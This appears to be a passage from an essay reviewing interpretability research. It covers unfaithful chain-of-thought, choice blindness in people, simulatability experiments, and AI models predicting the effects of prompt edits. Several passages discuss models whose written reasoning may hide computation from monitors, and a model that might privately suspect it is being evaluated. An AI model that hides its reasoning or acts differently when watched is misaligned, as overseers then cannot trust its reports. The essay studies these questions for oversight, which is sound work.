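Reading a model's reasoning is more useful for catching complicated misbehaviour, which may require written steps, than for finding a simple bias, which can affect an answer without any. A more capable model may also be able to do in its activations what an older one had to write down, so its written reasoning may reveal less. Even necessary steps can be incomplete. They might show how a model used a hint to reach an answer without showing why it trusted the hint.

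*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes comparing a model's written reasoning with its internal computation. It builds compact attribution graphs for selected sentences of the reasoning to look for discrepancies between what the model wrote and what it computed. This could flag suspicious steps, although a mismatch might also come from something the graph left out.

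### People who explain choices they did not make

People also give false accounts of their own decisions. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked them to choose the more attractive face. The researchers sometimes secretly handed people the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Many people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons anyway. The researchers call this choice blindness. They later found few systematic differences in wording between these explanations and explanations of real choices.

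As with Claude's two calculations, nobody could have reliably identified the false accounts from the text. Johansson and colleagues knew which accounts were false because they had a separate record of each choice. A network's activations are such a record, but researchers still have to interpret them.

A 2021 study by Rebouillat and colleagues suggests that when people explain a decision, they can draw on real information about it and fill gaps from other sources, rather than simply making up reasons afterwards. The study used a brain-computer interface to give people true or misleading feedback about their own decisions. Their reports depended partly on the feedback and partly on internal evidence about what they had decided, and misleading feedback had more influence when that evidence was weak. People could still be very confident in a wrong report.

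The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished reporting one's thoughts from explaining them. People can often report what they are attending to during a task, such as the number they are adding. Explaining why they reached a conclusion requires further inference, which may be wrong. A 2011 review of 94 studies found that simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on how accurately people did a task, whereas having to describe or explain their thinking was associated with changes in performance.

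When a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning is a little like thinking aloud, while Claude's reply about carrying the 1 is more like an explanation given afterward. The comparison has limits, since people and language models produce their reports differently. But for both, it seems better to ask which information a particular report depends on than whether self-reports are reliable in general. An experimenter can test whether a report depends on some information by changing that information and seeing whether the report changes too.

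### When a story is safe to use

People need stories about networks because even a pruned graph is too large to hold in mind. A story is reasonably safe to use if its author states what it leaves out and what intervention result would show it is wrong.

Which omissions matter depends on what the reader wants to do. A doctor who wants to know whether a model used a patient's blood pressure may not care about its grammar features, but she does need to know if a colleague's guess in the notes also affected the diagnosis. It would help her to know that researchers had traced only the path through the symptoms and had not checked what the model would answer without the guess. A general warning that every explanation is incomplete would not give her that information.

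A better story of how the model added 36 and 59 is only slightly longer than the model's own. One path estimated the sum at about 92, another worked out that it ends in 5, and together they led to 95. Whoever tells this story should add that it simplifies the first path, which is several paths of different precision, and that it doesn't explain how the model directed its attention to the two numbers.

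An experiment could also distinguish the two-path story from the school method. Researchers have already replaced one entry in the model's table of sums with another while it was predicting a date, and the last digit changed as they expected. They could similarly replace the entry for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2, leaving the estimate alone. The last digit should then be 3. If the model used the school method, it would have nothing to carry, so the tens would add up to 8 and it would answer 83. If the two-path story is right, it should answer 93, the number ending in 3 that is closest to 92.

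## Whether people predict a system better once they have the words

Researchers could swap an entry in Claude's table of sums to test whether the two-path story helps people predict the model's answers, as well as whether the story is accurate. They could tell the story to half of a group, tell the other half nothing, and compare how well each half predicts the answers after the swap. The closest experiments so far have had mixed results, and several used AI models in place of people.

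### The simulatability test

An explanation makes a system simulatable if it helps people predict what the system will do. Researchers show a person some of the system's inputs and outputs, with or without an explanation, and ask her to predict its output for inputs she hasn't seen. The usual score is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The subtraction matters because people can often predict a system they know nothing about. If a chatbot gets 90% of general-knowledge questions right, a well-read person can predict about 90% of its answers by answering the questions correctly herself. Her predictions on the questions it gets wrong therefore show more about whether she understands it.

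In the counterfactual version, researchers alter an input that the person has already seen, and she predicts how the system will respond to the change. This is closer to the what-if questions that someone who understands a system should be able to answer. (The AlphaZero grandmasters took a related test when they looked for the program's moves in new positions.)

### Seeing through a model and missing its mistakes

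In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was far simpler than a modern network, but the results are mainly about the people using it, and people's limits have not changed since.

The model multiplied each input by a fixed number and added up the results. One version used two inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some people saw a clear model, with all its numbers on the screen, and others saw a black box that showed only the predicted price. The two-input and eight-input versions gave the same rounded price for every apartment but one, so almost any difference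 between the groups had to come from how the model looked.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve more. People given a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Those given the clear two-input model guessed its predictions best, while those given the clear eight-input model did worst, behind even the people given black-box models.

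Being better at guessing what the model would predict did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, they followed the clear two-input model no more closely than the eight-input black box, although they would have done better on average by copying either one.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 above the same apartment with one. People who could see this rule corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The other apartment, a real one, had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a clear model made larger errors on its price than people with a black box, and a group with no model made the smallest errors.

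A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. But in a third, with 1,000 people, the clear models did no harm. These people had estimated every price before they learned there was a model, which may have made them look at each apartment more carefully.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. First, the numbers on the screen could distract people from noticing that an apartment was odd. Second, people who understood the model guessed that it would predict an inflated price, and may then have kept their own estimates close to that figure. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they started from a lower figure, and this misunderstanding may have helped them.

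The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step. People with a clear model still corrected the odd prices less than people with a black-box model, so the guesses can't be the whole explanation. When a message warned people about the unusual combination of rooms, the difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

A vocabulary for networks could have the same side effect. People might learn to predict a model's usual answers but become less likely to notice an absurd one. Tests of a vocabulary should therefore include cases where the system is badly wrong, and check whether people object to its answers as well as whether they can predict them. The apartment experiments used one simple kind of model and people with no special training, so engineers who examine networks for a living might do better.

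### Explanations that language models write

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary English, which readers don't have to learn. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict the answers of GPT-4, now an old model. They used yes/no questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Each of 28 volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered question, in which "all birds" might become "some birds", for example. In a second phase, the volunteers could also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

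Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance.

The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helps when it states a rule they can also apply to the altered question. Some explanations instead contained a detail that sounded relevant but didn't determine the answer. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a persuasive explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

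*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, compared kinds of explanation, but another model, GPT-5-mini, made the predictions. Three small open models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the rate at which GPT-5-mini's predictions exactly matched the answers of one of these models, Llama 3 8B.

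| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3.2 |
| The influential evidence, reworded by a model to read well | 1.7 |
| The most influential single word | −0.3 |

Fluent wording added very little, and single words were no help. But the 24-point gain overstates how much the reasoning revealed about Llama. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was 18.2 points. Much of the benefit probably came from facts about the passage, which would help predict the answers of any competent reader. An explanation can therefore get a high simulatability score because it contains information about the subject rather than the system. Testing each explanation on a different system as well, as Hong and Roth did,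 is a good way to check for this.

### Predicting what a prompt edit will do

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked whether access to a model's activations helps predict its behaviour. This is the study of prompt edits that Bazzani and Mossing cite. AI models made all the predictions, so the results aren't direct evidence about people.

The researchers started from odd behaviour in realistic conversations. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, when it gives 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, apparently because of the names "max" and "min". After an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

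Thousands of such experiments gave the researchers a list of edits with known effects. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the shift was 15 points or less. A predictor read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools up to five times: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

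The scores below are for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts. Each score is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to a randomly chosen edit that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
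| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. More tool calls made no difference, and the result was the same when Opus predicted the behaviour of a smaller model.

The predictors used the descriptions they read, and in one case this led to a wrong prediction. Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch. It chose the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, because it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus predicted that changing the default would make no difference. With the transcript alone, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

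Descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. When an edit mattered, the description stated outright that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. Softer clues were common, but they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what would happen under a different prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also consider that the information may be there but current tools don't extract it, or that finding it may require access to the weights. The last possibility fits Šekrst and Geld's point that a state's effect depends on the layers after it.

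The tools might still suggest causes that nobody had thought of. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had helped to explain a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and asked for five possible causes. In one case, a model had answered English prompts in Russian. Opus 4.1 included the published cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. A good guesser could therefore have found this cause without the autoencoder's description, though a description may still save time when someone has thousands of transcripts to search.

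The tools might still be useful to people. Opus reads transcripts very well, so a tool has less to add for it than for a person, who might miss things that Opus notices. The predictors also couldn't change activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment. And the tools have done better at finding secrets that researchers trained into a model, where the description contains information that the conversation doesn't.

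### How words make room in memory

Part of the difficulty is that people can hold only a few separate items in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the number at about seven, and Nelson Cowan later argued that it is nearer four. But a single item can contain a lot of information. Someone who recognises the dates 1066 and 1945 can hold the digits 1, 0, 6, 6, 1, 9, 4, 5 in mind as two items instead of eight.

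Chunking is the psychologists' term for remembering several items as one familiar group. In a 1973 study by William Chase and Herbert Simon, a chess master who looked at a position for five seconds could rebuild far more of it than a beginner could. Most of this advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random, because there were no familiar groups to recognise.

A word helps by letting people treat a group as one item. "Estimate the size, find the last digit" is two items, though each stands for many features. Without the names, a reader would have to follow the features one by one and would probably lose track. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) gives a small example from a program that detects fake reviews. When people saw only the words that influenced the program, their interpretations were speculative and inconsistent. When they also saw names for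 broader patterns, such as extreme superlatives, eight participants began to reason about the patterns. This shows that they thought about the program differently, but not that they predicted it better.

A new word reduces what people have to remember only after they have learned it. Until then, they have to remember its definition too. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, in which 100 people worked with explanations of different sizes. Longer explanations and more "cognitive chunks", meaning newly defined concepts, made people slower and less satisfied. A test that introduces ten new words and measures predictions five minutes later may therefore underestimate how much the vocabulary helps. It would be fairer to give people time to practise, and to give the comparison group the same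 time with the system.

### Feeling that one understands

People are also poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks. After trying to write down, step by step, how the devices work, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

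According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues found a similar illusion with explanations of AI. People who had read the explanations felt they understood a system but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. Hong and Roth's volunteers seem to have had the same illusion, since their confidence jumped while their accuracy barely improved. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people tried to work out an agent's goal from several kinds of explanation, and with one kind, the more confident they were, the less often they were right.

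Ratings of understanding are weak evidence that a vocabulary works. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text written by a language model to technical charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. They could have learned something about the systems, or the charts could only have felt less confusing. Asking people to predict a few outputs before rating their understanding would help distinguish these possibilities, and might also lead them to rate it more honestly.

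### An AI model as the reader

If people can hold only a few items in mind and misjudge what they know, an AI model, which can read millions of words without tiring, could read the descriptions for them. Researchers already use AI models in place of volunteers, mainly to save money, and the results show how much the two can differ.

AI judges and people make similar predictions on simple tasks. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini and three people used the labels of sparse-autoencoder features to predict when the features would be active, and their predictions matched 97.3% of the time. (If the features were usually inactive, some of this agreement came from everyone answering "no".) But in Hong and Roth's study, an AI judge and volunteers made the same yes/no prediction only about 60% of the time, when random guesses would match about half the time. Explanations also raised accuracy by about 15 percentage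 points for a strong AI judge and 30 for a weak one, compared with 2 for people. Testing the explanations only on AI judges would therefore have greatly overestimated their value to people.

AI readers can also predict a system well while barely using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a smaller model would classify texts, such as short biographies by profession. The smaller model got half of the test cases wrong, so a reader who always gave the correct answer would score 50%. On several sets of texts, the AI readers scored over 70% with no explanation and no examples. They must have predicted at least 40% of the smaller model's mistakes, perhaps because the same texts confused both. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly. In one comparison, two explanation methods had the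 same average score, although one gave a sensible description of what the model associated with dentists ("D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth") and the other gave an unhelpful one ("Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor").

Hiding the names of the professions behind labels like "Class 1" forces the reader to use the explanation, but an explanation can then help just by revealing what the labels mean. The most successful explanation in Poché and colleagues' tests was a dummy that simply named the profession behind each label. The reader could then classify the biographies itself, without learning anything about how the smaller model made its decisions.

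These results make AI readers a poor substitute for people in tests of a vocabulary. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a stand-in reader with the same architecture as the model it predicts, which may make it even less like a person. Researchers who use such readers to improve a vocabulary could end up with words that work for models but puzzle people, such as "lack", which shortens Gemma's answers.

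Whether an AI reader is useful depends on what the person wants. If she only needs to know what a model will do with a certain prompt, she can run the model, and nobody has to understand it. If she has to decide whether to trust the model, the reader must report back to her in words. She then has the original problem again with a shorter text, plus a second network whose workings she can't follow. The report may also be overconfident. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and found that the explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

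But moving the problem can still make it easier, if the reader returns a claim that a person can check. The AI investigator that studied Gemma's mistake had to run many experiments, at a cost of a dollar or two. It concluded that the names "max" and "min" cause the error, and a programmer can test that by renaming them and asking again, without having to trust the investigator or know how it works. She would have no such simple test for a claim that Gemma privately suspected it was being evaluated.
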